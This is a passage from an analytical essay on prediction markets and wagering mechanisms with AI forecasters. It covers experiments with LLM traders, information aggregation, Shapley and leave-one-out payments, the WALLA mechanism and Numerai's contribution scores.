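The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of method. Superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045 (p < 0.001), while the difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The researchers didn't assign the superforecasters at random, and most of those who could choose preferred the polls. The markets that lost to team polls in the 2017 study by Atanasov et al. were double auctions.

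Much of the polls' remaining lead among superforecasters may have come from extremizing. When the researchers multiplied the log-odds of the superforecasters' market prices by 1.32, the factor that had worked best in the previous season, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. The prices had been too close to 50%, possibly because they were expensive to move. Each trader started with $10,000 of play money, and moving a price from 50% to 60% cost about $5,500. Spending all $10,000 on one question would have moved its price from 50% to only about 66%.

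These experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to real payments from a market maker. Participants received a fixed gift certificate for making enough forecasts, and those who did well in the market earned a place on a leaderboard. The top 2% could become superforecasters the next season, which may have encouraged risky bets.

Market earnings were also an unreliable guide to skill. Among ordinary forecasters, rank in one season correlated with rank in the next at 0.20 in the markets, compared with 0.38 in the polls. A single large bet can account for much of a trader's profit. If a sponsor lets AI forecasters keep their winnings, some will therefore gain influence through luck.

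Bossaerts and others, whom Galanis also cites, provide better evidence on payment from real logarithmic markets. They identified informed traders by their trading patterns and found that these traders were a small minority. Only they earned the profits that the mechanism should pay for information, and markets that included them forecast better.

Even a good market price can leave out some of what the traders know. In an experiment with double auctions, researchers asked traders to state their own probability each time they placed an order. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining these statements with the market price produced significantly more accurate forecasts than the price alone. The operator of a market of AI forecasters could record each one's probability before it trades, at almost no cost, and check whether combining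 these probabilities with the price also improves accuracy there.

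## Do markets of AI traders bring private information together?

A logarithmic market maker rewards traders for acting on what they know, but the final price will reflect everyone's knowledge only if later traders can work out what earlier trades reveal. Economists test whether they can by giving each trader a piece of the evidence. The pieces together settle the question, and traders learn about each other's pieces mainly through prices. The experimenter knows which answer the combined evidence supports and can easily see how far the market fell short, which nobody can do for a live question about world events.

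### Questions that a price can and can't settle

On some questions, even traders who reason perfectly can fail to combine what they know. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if a candidate becomes president. One trader, from Iowa, knows whether the candidate will win the state's caucus. The other, a political analyst, knows whether the national result will match Iowa's. Together they know whether the candidate will become president. But if each trader thinks the other's fact is equally likely to be true or false, both value the contract at $0.50 whatever they know themselves. Neither has a reason to trade, so neither learns what the other knows.

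Now suppose the contract pays only if the candidate wins both Iowa and the presidency. It opens at $0.25. The Iowan moves the price to $0.50 after learning that the candidate won Iowa, or to zero after learning that the candidate lost there. If the analyst sees $0.50, he can tell that the candidate won Iowa, and he moves the price to $1 or zero.

In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) calls a contract separable if the deadlock in the first example can't occur. That is, whatever the traders believed at the start, as long as the contract's value is uncertain, at least one trader might have information that makes it disagree with the price. He proved that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable contract ends up where the traders' combined information would put it. If the price stalled anywhere else, some trader could expect to profit by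 moving it. Contracts that pay in only one state of the world, such as the contract on winning both contests, are always separable.

A contract that isn't separable will fail to combine traders' information for some starting beliefs, but not necessarily for all. If the candidate had a 51% chance in Iowa, the analyst would value the presidential contract at $0.51 or $0.49, and a perfect reasoner could learn the analyst's fact from that difference. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out that separability also depends on who knows what. The presidential contract, for example, would become separable if one trader knew both facts. Chen and colleagues suggest opening a second market on the Iowa result instead. The Iowan trades there, and the analyst reads that price before trading on the presidency.

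Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders reason perfectly, expect the others to do so, and can keep trading indefinitely. Real people can violate these assumptions. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed in theory and in an experiment that separable contracts can fail to bring traders' information together when traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. The opening price can then affect the result, even though the market maker who sets it has no private information.

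### Three traders and three facts

Galanis tested AI traders on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. This depended on whether its sales met their targets in countries A, B and C, and sales had a 50% chance of doing so in each country. Three traders took turns trading with a logarithmic market maker (b = 100), in a fixed order, for three, six or nine rounds. Each started with £1,000. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so the traders didn't have to calculate it.

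The experiment had four versions, all with separable contracts. In the first three, trader 1 knew the result for country A, trader 2 for B and trader 3 for C. In the fourth and hardest, trader 1 knew the results for B and C, trader 2 for A and C, and trader 3 for A and B. The table compares the experiment's median result with what would happen if every trader moved the price to its own estimate and ignored the others' trades.

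| Version | Answer is "yes" if | Actual sales | Price of "yes" after traders 1, 2 and 3, with perfect reasoning | Final probability of the right answer if traders ignore each other | Median in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two targets are met | all met | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 | nearly 1 |
| Medium | all three are met | only C missed | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 1 | nearly 1 |
| Hard | all three are met | all met | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
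| Very hard | exactly two are met | all met | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The very hard version requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. Trader 1 knows that B and C met their targets, so the answer depends on A, and trader 1 sets the price at 0.50. If both B and C had missed, trader 1 would have set the price at 0, so everyone can tell that at least one of them met its target. Trader 2 knows that A and C met their targets and also chooses 0.50. If C had missed, trader 2 could have inferred that B met its target and would have moved the price to 0 or 1. Trader 3 can therefore infer from the unchanged price that C met its target. Trader 3 already knows about A and B, so it should set the price at 0.

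In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. Eight teams had three copies of one model, and four teams mixed different models. Across all four versions, the median market gave the right answer a probability of 0.91.

That figure overstates how much the traders learned from one another. In the medium version, trader 3 knows that the answer is "no" and always trades last, so the market should succeed even if the traders ignore each other's trades. In the very hard version, traders who ignored each other would also produce the median of 0.50. Only in the easy and hard versions did the market do better than it would have if the traders had ignored each other.

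Some of that improvement may have come from careless trading. In one easy market, trader 1 correctly estimated a 75% chance of "yes" but spent £465 on shares, pushing the price to 0.995. By its own estimate, its expected loss was about £65, while stopping at 0.75 would have given it an expected profit of £13. In its private notes, it described 0.995 as still below its estimate. The other two traders then each bought 500 more shares at almost £1 apiece. Because "yes" was the right answer, the overbuying moved the price closer to the correct value.

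The weakest teams show the same problem on a larger scale. Their prices drifted to about 0.75 in both the hard version, where the right price was 1, and the very hard version, where it was 0. Galanis concludes that their apparent success in the hard version was mostly noise.

The traders also lost an average of £46 each, whereas they would have earned an average of £25 if every market had reached the right price. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit. A sponsor that expected to pay about £75 per market for information would instead have collected £138 and, in many cases, received a misleading price.

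Those losses also suggest that the reported average error of 5.18 is too high. Galanis measures error as the negative of the logarithmic score, and by the market maker's formula, an average loss of £46 implies an average error of only about 2.1. The discrepancy probably arises because extreme prices entered the data as exactly 0 or 1. A wrong price of that kind counts as an error of 34.5, a larger error than three traders with £1,000 each could have caused. The medians don't have this problem.

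### What helped and what didn't

Letting the traders post public comments did not significantly improve the final price. Honest comments would have settled every market immediately, but the traders revealed little. Their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 84 for their private notes. In the easy market described above, the first three comments expressed confidence in "yes" without mentioning any of the sales results.

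Extra rounds and instructions to plan ahead made no significant difference either. Ostrovsky's theorem predicts this because the price should be right in every case, but many prices were wrong, so these results don't support the theorem. The traders also showed little sign of planning. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds. Traders 1 and 2 didn't reveal more on their own last turns, when they could no longer gain by withholding information.

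The opening price had no detectable effect on average, but in the very hard version the worst markets did worse when they opened closer to the truth. Galanis doesn't explain this, but it could happen if traders treat every price change as evidence about the answer. The right answer is "no", so the opening price closest to the truth is 0.30. Trader 1 correctly raises it to 0.50, and a trader who misreads that as evidence for "yes" will push it higher. If the market opens at 0.70, trader 1 lowers it to 0.50, and a trader who misreads that as evidence for "no" will push it lower, towards the right answer.

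The hard version has a similar trap. Trader 1 should set the price at 0.25 after learning that A met its target, even though 0.25 is below every opening price in the experiment. A fall to 0.25 is therefore good news, because trader 1 would have set the price at 0 if A had missed its target.

Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the prompt summarised the earlier results, and accuracy didn't improve. The average error rose slightly, but the increase was statistically significant only under a test that treated all the markets as independent. The traders also became more secretive. However, this was a weak test of whether AI traders can learn from feedback, because the summary included findings (for example, that trading third was most profitable and that complex markets were less accurate) but no guidance on how to interpret a price and no examples of the traders' own past mistakes.

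More capable models did better, mainly by making fewer very large errors. A team's score on a general index of model capability was strongly associated with lower average error but not significantly associated with median error. Traders earned about £14 more for each extra point in their own score and £11 less for each extra point in their team's average score. If every trader on a team were a copy of the same model and that model improved by one point, each would gain about £3.

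Mixing models of different capability reduced errors only among the worst markets. This is weak evidence about the value of variety because there were only four mixed teams. The order of trading also complicates the comparison, since in two of those teams the strongest model traded first and the weakest traded last, setting the final price. The study measured variety by the spread in the models' capability scores, so the result doesn't show whether models with different training interpret each other's trades better.

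### The April 2026 models

In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three teams each had three copies of one model, and a fourth had one copy of each model. In the next table, a market is right if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth, and confidently wrong if it was within 0.1 of the opposite answer.

| Version | Right: all January teams | Right: four most capable January teams | Right: April teams | Confidently wrong: all January teams | Confidently wrong: four most capable January teams | Confidently wrong: April teams |
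|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 66.0% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 86.8% | 100% | 15.2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 43.8% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

The biggest improvement was in the medium version, where trader 3 only has to act on what it already knows. The April models were clearly better at basic trading, but we can't infer much from this about whether they could learn from each other's trades. The easy version provides better evidence, because the market there can't properly reach the right price unless someone makes an inference. In the hard version, the gain of about 7 percentage points over all the January teams is within the margin of error.

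In the very hard version, the newer models made fewer confident mistakes than the January teams as a whole but weren't right more often. Two thirds of their markets ended within 0.1 of 0.50, up from 38% in January. A price of 0.50 is safer for someone who bets on it than a confidently wrong price, but it provides no information.

Trader 3 might follow the reasoning and still leave the price near 0.50. The unchanged price is informative only if trader 2 would have moved it had C missed its target. If trader 3 thinks there is a 50% chance that trader 2 would have done so, the right price is 1/3, not 0. Trader 3 should go below 0.10 only if it puts that chance at 89% or more, and it should stay above 0.40 if it puts the chance below one in three. Hedging could therefore be a sensible response to unreliable partners. An experiment could distinguish this from a failure to follow the reasoning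 by pairing an AI trader with two programs that trade perfectly and telling it that they do.

Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results may understate what current AI traders can do.

### How people compare

Human traders can combine private information, but not reliably. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) recounts Plott and Sunder's classic laboratory work. In 1982, they found that prices could spread insiders' knowledge to uninformed traders. In 1988, they took on the harder problem of whether a market could identify a state that no single trader knew. Galanis notes that markets could do this in some settings, such as when traders had a full set of contracts covering the possible states, but not in others. The laboratory markets that Page and Siemroth analysed also left out much of what traders knew privately.

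Experience seems to help human traders pool their information. Maresca cites Forsythe and Lundholm, who found that markets combined information better when traders had used the same kind of market repeatedly and all knew how the payoffs worked. Galanis told the AI traders how the payoffs worked, but each market started afresh, so they never gained that experience.

The very hard version resembles a well-known logic puzzle in which people must work out the colour of their own hat from what others say or don't say. The January models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked, but nothing in their notes suggested that they recognised it in the market. People also struggle with such problems. Galanis cites Weber, who found that nearly everyone solved the simplest version of a similar game but far fewer solved those that required more steps.

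Galanis judges the limit on the AI traders' depth of reasoning to be close to the human one. He cites Kneeland's estimate that 93% of people act rationally in simple games, but only 44% also expect others to be rational and to believe that everyone else is too. Trader 3 needs that depth of reasoning in the very hard version, where only 17% of the April markets reached the right price. That looks worse than the human figure, but the comparison is loose because Kneeland's subjects had no prices to interpret.

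*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compares AI traders with people more directly, using double auctions in which traders buy and sell a good. Prices moved less reliably towards the level where supply meets demand when the traders were AIs. By contrast, Galanis cites an experiment by Henning and others in which AI traders kept an asset's price near its underlying value while human traders produced bubbles. AI traders may do well when they can calculate a value themselves but badly when they have to learn it from others.

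Maresca's own experiment fits this pattern. He ran 400 markets, each with ten GPT-5.2 traders, on events with a true probability of 5% or 95%. Each trader saw 200 random draws from the true probability, so its own estimate would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of it. Accurate prices in such a market show that traders act on what they know, but these traders had little to learn from each other.

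Traders may also keep useful information out of the price because they don't want to tie up their money. In the same experiment, they put 75% of their wealth into the market when the event was four days away, but only 17% when it was two years away. Paying interest on their holdings raised the two-year figure to 62%. The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, perhaps because each trader was so well informed that a few trades were enough to correct the price.

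### Nothing to add, or no way to understand it

A market of AI traders can fail because the traders have nothing different to contribute, or because they can't interpret each other's trades. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes copies of one model that see different material from different models that see the same question with no extra material. Galanis's teams of copies had different facts, so their failures came from how they traded. In Begin and colleagues' market, copies of one model saw the same question and tended to be wrong together, so even perfect trading could have gained little.

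Traders with the same information can sometimes help a market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated markets that mixed AI traders with others who traded at random. Adding more AI traders improved the price, and their agreement sped this up when the information they shared was accurate. But the price in such a market can't reflect information that none of the traders have.

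The two failures need different remedies. If traders have nothing different to contribute, an operator can give them different documents or search tools. If they can't interpret each other's trades, new documents won't help much, but simpler questions might. In Galanis's very hard version, separate markets on sales in A, B and C would let each trader directly reveal what it knows, and anyone could count how many targets the company had met. This is the same solution as the extra market on Iowa, though Chen and colleagues warn that some questions would need an impractically large number of markets.

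An operator that controls all the traders can check how well they combine information by giving everything they know to a fresh copy of the model and asking for a forecast. In Galanis's markets, the copy would only have to count to three. If the copy's forecasts are consistently more accurate than the market's, the traders are failing to combine what they know. If the copy's forecasts are no better, the traders may have little to combine, or the model may be unable to use the extra evidence. Separate companies have the most reason to use a market, but they can't run this test if they refuse to share their evidence.

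## Can each forecaster be paid for what it adds to the rest?

Companies that refuse to share their evidence still hand over their forecasts, so a sponsor can measure how much each forecast improves the pool. This improvement is the company's marginal contribution. The simplest way to pay for it is leave-one-out payment, in which the sponsor waits until the outcome is known, scores the pool with and without the company's forecast, and pays the company the difference between the two scores.

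Suppose two copies of one forecaster have read the same article. Their evidence is worth $6 to the sponsor, whether the sponsor has one copy or both. A third forecaster has independent evidence worth another $4, so the full pool is worth $10. Removing either copy doesn't lower the pool's value, so leave-one-out payment gives the copies $0 each and the third forecaster $4. The sponsor gets $10 worth of information for $4, but neither copy's operator has a reason to run it again. If both stop, the pool's value falls by $6.

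The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages a forecaster's marginal contribution over every order in which the forecasters could join. Whichever copy joins first adds $6, and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so each is paid $3. The third forecaster is paid $4, and the payments add up to the pool's full value of $10. Ten copies would get 60 cents each. A logarithmic market maker would pay the whole $6 to the copy that traded first. If the sponsor drew the trading order at random, each copy's average payment would equal its Shapley value.

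Leave-one-out payments can also add up to more than the information is worth. In the earlier example of the Iowan and the political analyst, neither trader's fact was worth anything without the other's. If the two facts together are worth $10, removing either trader loses the full $10, so the sponsor pays each trader $10, or $20 in total. The Shapley value gives them $5 each.

The Mantic experiment in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* came close to the case of the two copies. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could replace each other, while Grok 4 was the hardest to replace. A sponsor who paid each model in proportion to how much worse the best team did without it would have given Grok 4 roughly 70% of the money, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost nothing.

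A forecaster's contribution also depends on how the sponsor combines the forecasts. The $6 example assumes a pool that ignores duplicates, but a plain average gives them extra weight. Suppose three forecasters each have an error variance of 1, and two are identical while the third is independent. Their average has an error variance of 0.556, which falls to 0.5 if one copy is dropped. Each copy's contribution is therefore negative, and a sponsor who paid by contribution would charge both copies for error caused by the sponsor's use of a plain average.

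### Exaggerating to move the pool

Payment by contribution rewards a forecaster for making the pool accurate, even if that takes a dishonest report. Suppose the sponsor averages two forecasts and scores the result with the Brier score. One forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 and expects the other to report 0.5. Under leave-one-out payment, it expects to earn the most when the average is 0.7, so its best report is 0.9. It expects to earn 0.04 from that report and 0.03 from an honest one.

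The Shapley value weakens this temptation but doesn't remove it. In half the orders, the forecaster joins first and the sponsor scores its report alone. If an empty pool counts as a forecast of 0.5, the forecaster's best report is 0.74.

Exaggeration can help the sponsor when the forecaster has correctly guessed what the other will report. But if both forecasters believe 0.7 and each wrongly expects the other to report 0.5, leave-one-out payment leads them both to report 0.9. The pool is then also 0.9.

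### Staking money on a forecast

A wagering mechanism avoids the problem by paying for relative accuracy. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed one that needs no sponsor. Each forecaster submits a probability and puts a stake into a common pot. Its profit is:

stake × (own score − stake-weighted average of everyone's scores)

The score must come from a proper rule. It must also lie between 0 and 1, so that no forecaster can lose more than its stake. One minus the Brier score meets both requirements. The table shows three forecasters who together stake $40.

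| Forecaster | Stake | Forecast | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | 0.9 | $1.40 | −$3.60 |
| Second | $10 | 0.7 | $0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Third | $20 | 0.5 | −$2.00 | $4.00 |

Lambert and colleagues proved that this weighted-score mechanism has seven properties:

- Budget balance: profits and losses cancel out.
- Anonymity: payments depend on forecasts and stakes, not on who submits them.
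- Truthfulness: an honest report gives the highest expected profit.
- Normality: if a forecaster raises its own expected profit by changing its report, nobody else's expected profit rises.
- Sybilproofness: forecasters who agree can't change their total payment by splitting or merging their accounts.
- Individual rationality: an honest forecaster never expects to lose, judging by its own beliefs.
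- Monotonicity: a larger stake increases the expected profit or the expected loss.

They also proved that no other smooth rule has the first five properties, apart from versions whose scoring rule varies with the total amount staked.

Although the mechanism guarantees that no forecaster expects to lose, the forecasters' profits add up to zero, so they can all expect to gain only if each keeps its own belief while knowing that the others disagree. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) describe the Brier version as designed for people with such fixed beliefs. Forecasters who treated each other's bets as evidence would have less reason to bet.

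The mechanism also pays a copy as much per dollar as the original. If someone copied the first forecaster and staked another $10 on 0.9, each would earn $1.12 when the event happened. Together they would take $2.24 from the pot, up from $1.40, for the same evidence.

### Why honest payment can't follow contribution

No smooth payment rule can keep these properties and also pay each forecaster for its contribution. A step in the proof by Lambert and colleagues shows that if a smooth rule is truthful and normal, each payment must be a sum of separate terms, one for each forecaster's report, so no term can depend on how two reports relate to each other.

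To see why, take two forecasters who report different probabilities. Truthfulness and normality imply that a tiny change to an honest report has no expected effect on anyone's payment, whatever the other reports are. Any interaction between the two reports must therefore average zero whether the event's probability is the first forecaster's report or the second's. On a yes/no question, the interaction has one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so it can average zero at two different probabilities only if both values are zero.

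A forecaster's marginal contribution depends on what the others report. When a sponsor averages two forecasts, the Brier score of the average is lower than the mean of the two individual scores by a quarter of the squared distance between the forecasts, so the improvement depends on both reports. Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, conclude that payments based on marginal contribution can't be truthful, normal, budget-balanced and anonymous all at once.

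A logarithmic market maker seems to avoid this problem, but only because its traders do the combining themselves. Each trader adds its own evidence to the price, so it can be paid the new price's score minus the old price's score, and the payment still reflects what it added. However, the sponsor has to subsidize the market, and the payments depend on who trades first.

Vitali and Pinson chose to keep all four properties and pay for accuracy. In their test, the models' pay did not track their weights in the pool. Nine models forecast the output of Belgium's offshore wind farms, using weather forecasts from three agencies. A simulated client paid £100 a day, which the models shared according to their scores, while an algorithm separately learned how much weight to give each model. A neural network that used German weather forecasts gained large weights over the year but ranked eighth in pay,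 with about £3,370 over ten months. A model that used European forecasts had low weights for the upper and lower ends of the range but earned about £3,389, within £1 of the best-paid model.

The weights are only a rough guide to contribution. Each group of three models used the same weather forecasts, so an algorithm could give more weight to one of them even if another would have done nearly as well. I find it more striking that the best-paid and worst-paid models earned within about 1% of each other, because all the scores were close to the maximum. Lambert and colleagues had warned that small differences in scores would weaken the incentive to forecast well. Their remedy uses some forecasters' reports to set a narrower scoring range for the others, but it loses normality and sybilproofness.

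Vitali and Pinson also describe an alternative in which the client pays in proportion to how much the pool improves on the client's own forecast, and the payment is divided among the forecasters by Shapley value. The client could then pay less by overstating the accuracy of its own forecast, so someone would have to audit that forecast.

### A sure profit from averaging the others

As with peer scores, a forecaster can make a sure profit under a weighted-score mechanism by averaging the others' forecasts. Suppose two others with equal stakes report 0.4 and 0.8, and a third reports 0.6. If the event happens, the others' Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, and the third forecaster's is 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the others average 0.40 and the third scores 0.36. Either way, the third forecaster beats the others' average score by 0.04, which is the diversity term of their two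 forecasts.

Chen, Devanur and colleagues worked out the full range of reports that guarantee a profit (*Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*), which here runs from about 0.55 to 0.63. Reporting honestly still gives a forecaster the highest expected payment. A forecaster that believed 0.7 would expect to beat the others by 0.05 by reporting 0.7, but it would lose money if the event didn't happen.

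Comparing a forecaster's score with the score of the others' pool, instead of with their average score, fixes this problem. The pool of 0.4 and 0.8 is 0.6, so a forecaster that also reports 0.6 gets zero. A forecaster can score higher than the pool on one outcome only by scoring lower on the other.

This change has to give up normality. Chen and colleagues proved that a normal wagering mechanism always allows arbitrage when the other forecasters disagree, as long as payments vary smoothly with reports and nobody loses money when all reports match. In their example, three forecasters with equal stakes report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the middle one believes 0.4. The other two reports also average 0.4, so the middle forecaster earns nothing. If the first forecaster switches to 0.4, that average rises to 0.55 and the middle forecaster expects a profit.

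From the middle forecaster's perspective, its own pay went up when a rival improved. I don't think a sponsor should mind this. The reports of 0.1 and 0.7 had been cancelling each other's errors, and once one of them moved, the middle forecast added more to the rest of the pool.

### Stakes that measure an advantage

A sponsor could also use the stakes as weights in the pool, but the weighted-score mechanism makes them uninformative. Anyone who expects to beat the others should stake as much as possible, and everyone else should stake nothing. In July 2026, Luo, Pennock and Wang proposed a mechanism called WALLA in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that aims to fix this. It pays:

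w × (s − b − c × w)

Here w is the forecaster's stake, s is its score and b is a leave-one-out baseline, which depends only on the other forecasters' reports and stakes. The constant c sets a charge that grows with the square of the stake.

The forecaster's report affects only s, so for any stake above zero, its best report is its true belief, which has the highest expected score. This holds even if the forecaster has updated its belief after seeing the other reports. Under the weighted-score mechanism, however, a forecaster's own score counts for slightly more when the others stake more. If their stakes also carry information about the outcome, its best report can differ slightly from its true belief.

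The best stake follows from a short calculation. If a forecaster expects to beat the baseline by A, its expected payment is wA − cw². This is highest when:

w = A / (2c)

A forecaster that expects to lose to the baseline should stake nothing. With c at 0.5, the value the researchers used, the best stake equals the expected advantage. A forecaster with an advantage of 0.10 stakes 0.10 and expects to earn 0.005, while one with an advantage of 0.20 stakes 0.20 and expects 0.02.

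WALLA I's baseline is the stake-weighted average of the others' scores, which keeps normality but allows arbitrage. With the others at 0.4 and 0.8, a forecaster could report 0.6, stake 0.04 and collect 0.0008 whatever the outcome. WALLA II's baseline is the score of the others' stake-weighted pooled forecast, which prevents arbitrage but gives up normality.

Neither version balances its budget, because each forecaster faces a different baseline. Leaving a forecaster's own score out of its baseline can add to the total payments by at most the range of the scores times the largest stake. The charge on stakes takes back at least c times the square of the largest stake. The difference between these two amounts can never exceed:

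(range of scores)² / (4c)

When scores are between 0 and 1 and c is 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 0.5 per question, no matter how many forecasters take part. Doubling c would halve this limit, but also each forecaster's best stake.

The table summarises what each rule pays for and which of the four properties in the impossibility result it gives up.

| Rule | What it pays for | What it gives up |
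|---|---|---|
| Separate proper scores | Accuracy | Budget balance |
| Logarithmic market maker | Improving the latest price | Budget balance, and equal pay for early and late traders |
| Leave-one-out payment | The effect of removing the forecaster | Truthfulness, normality and budget balance |
| Shapley value | The average effect of adding the forecaster | Truthfulness and normality |
| Weighted-score mechanism | Accuracy relative to the group | None of the four, but it allows arbitrage |
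| WALLA I | Accuracy relative to the others' average score | Budget balance, and it allows arbitrage |
| WALLA II | Accuracy relative to the others' pool | Budget balance and normality |

### Tests with small models

The researchers tested WALLA with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models' forecasts unchanged and trained a small neural network for each model to set its stake based on the model's internal state. A model's own stake and payment are enough to calculate its past advantage, so it doesn't need access to the other models' forecasts.

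The next table shows the accuracy of the pooled answers on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. In the first row, four copies of one medical model answered questions about biomedical research, and one copy, chosen at random, saw the abstract of the relevant paper. The central system is a network that reads all the models' internal states at once, and separate companies would be unlikely to allow that access.

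| Test | Plain average | WALLA I | Central system | Best single forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies, one with the abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Four models, medical exams | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| Four models, general knowledge | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| Four models, school science | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

WALLA beat the plain average every time and came close to the central system, but it beat the best single forecaster only on the medical exams. Its largest gain came in the first row, where the stakes mainly had to reveal which copy had the abstract.

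The only forecasting test used 10,000 synthetic yes/no problems. Each had a starting probability of 0.1 or 0.9 and a warning signal that moved the correct probability towards 0.5. Only one copy of Gemma 2 saw the signal. This is a hard case for weighting forecasters by confidence, because the informed copy is the least certain, and confidence weights did worse than a plain average.

With four copies, the pool's forecast was on average 33 percentage points away from the right probability, and WALLA I cut that to 9. With 12 copies, it cut the distance only from 41 points to 24, while the central system got it down to 8 and an informed copy alone was about 10 points away. The best copy always had the largest stake, but the 11 uninformed copies had enough combined stake to keep the pool inaccurate. The paper's claim that WALLA matches centralised methods doesn't hold here.

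Staking also cost some of the models money. On the medical exams, two of the four models lost money on average. On the general knowledge questions, all four lost money, although two of those losses were within the margin of error. Each model could have avoided its losses by staking nothing.

The training method is probably one reason for the losses. For each past question, the researchers calculated the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which was zero whenever the model had done worse than the baseline. They then trained the network to predict that stake. Suppose a model is equally likely to beat the baseline by 0.3 or lose to it by 0.3. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should stake nothing, but its best stakes in hindsight are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15. A network that learns to stake 0.15 loses about 0.011 per question on average. The researchers note that their training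 method encourages models to keep participating, but in cases like this one, participating leads to losses.

These tests provide little evidence about how WALLA would perform in a real forecasting contest. The models are small by current standards, and none of the questions were about real future events. No model tried to misreport, so the case for honest reporting rests on the proof. In the tests with copies, only one copy had useful evidence, so the tests don't show what happens when two copies hold the same evidence.

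### An advantage isn't a contribution

Even a perfectly chosen stake can fail to show what a forecaster contributes. Suppose three forecasters are equally good, and each misses the right probability by independent noise with a variance of 0.04. Pooling any two gives a variance of 0.02, so each forecaster does worse than the pool of the other two by 0.02. Yet adding the third forecaster to that pool cuts the variance by about 0.007, to 0.013.

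Under WALLA II, each of these forecasters has an expected advantage of −0.02 and should stake nothing. Under WALLA I, each ties with the others' average score and should also stake nothing. If they all learn this, the pool has no weights and nobody earns anything. The sponsor could use a plain average instead, which would be the best pool here, but the forecasters would have no reason to keep submitting forecasts. The paper's proof that a stable set of stakes exists assumes that each forecaster's best stake changes smoothly as the others change theirs. That assumption can fail when the others' stakes all reach zero, because the baseline is then undefined.

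Luo, Pennock and Wang recognise that forecasters might learn to stop participating. They expect changes in models and questions to prevent any forecaster from learning its advantage perfectly. That may be true, but then the benefit of averaging equally good forecasters depends on some of them staking more than they should. I doubt companies would keep doing this with their own money.

Stakes can also mislead if each forecaster treats its own forecast as the true probability. It then expects an advantage over the others' pool equal to the squared distance between its forecast and that pool, so the forecasters who disagree most stake the most. Suppose two forecasters report 0.5 and a third reports 0.8. Under WALLA II with c at 0.5, the third stakes 0.09 and the others about 0.042 each. The third therefore gets more than half the weight, and the pool moves to about 0.65, while a plain average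 would be 0.60. This is useful if the third forecaster has private evidence, but harmful if it has made a mistake.

A forecaster's advantage matches its contribution most closely when it has much more information about a question than the others, as in the tests with a single abstract. If two copies had the abstract and the uninformed copies staked nothing, each informed copy would be compared with a baseline as good as its own forecast. Its best stake would then be zero, and the sponsor would pay nothing for the evidence, as under leave-one-out payment.

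### Numerai's contribution payments

Numerai, a hedge fund, already pays outside forecasters partly for what each adds to the rest. Participants submit predictions from their own models and may stake the company's cryptocurrency, NMR, on them. Numerai pays more NMR for good scores and destroys some of the stake after bad ones. It trades on its Meta Model, which it defines as the stake-weighted average of all the predictions. WALLA also uses stakes as weights.

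Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* defines the contribution score in two steps. Numerai first removes the part of a model's predictions that moves in line with the Meta Model, and then measures how the remainder varies with the actual results. If all the series have the same spread, the score is:

(model's correlation with the results) − (its correlation with the Meta Model) × (Meta Model's correlation with the results)

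Suppose the Meta Model has a correlation of 0.03 with the results. A model that is just as accurate, but has a correlation of 0.8 with the Meta Model, scores 0.03 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.006. A less accurate model, whose correlation is 0.02 with the results and 0.2 with the Meta Model, scores 0.014. An exact copy of the Meta Model scores zero.

As the impossibility result suggests, this payment can reward a participant for submitting something other than its best prediction. The participant with the first model could subtract the part it shares with the Meta Model and submit only the rest. Numerai converts submissions to ranks in its cryptocurrency contest, which gives them all about the same spread. This would stretch the distinctive part to the original spread, so it would score about 0.010 instead of 0.006. The participant would have to estimate the Meta Model in advance to do this.

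The score also differs from leave-one-out payment because it measures whether the Meta Model would improve with slightly more of a given model. If the Meta Model already has the right amount of each model, every model scores zero. For example, three equally accurate models with equal stakes and equal correlations with one another would each score zero, although removing any of them could make the Meta Model worse. Two copies of a model that should have more weight would both earn money until their combined stakes grew large enough.

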